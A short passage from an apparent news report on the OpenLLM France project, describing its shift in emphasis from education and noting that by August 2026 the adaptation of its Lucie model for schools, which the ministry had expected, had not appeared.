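Education remained one of the project's aims, but the emphasis changed. OpenLLM France says it works with educators on models for teachers and learners, and "above all" with experts who can raise awareness of AI's risks and promote good practice. On its site, it describes the Luciole models as general building blocks and lists no finished chatbot for schools. The ministry had said it expected an adaptation of Lucie during 2025. By August 2026, when the project's two funded years were due to end, the site still showed no sign of one.
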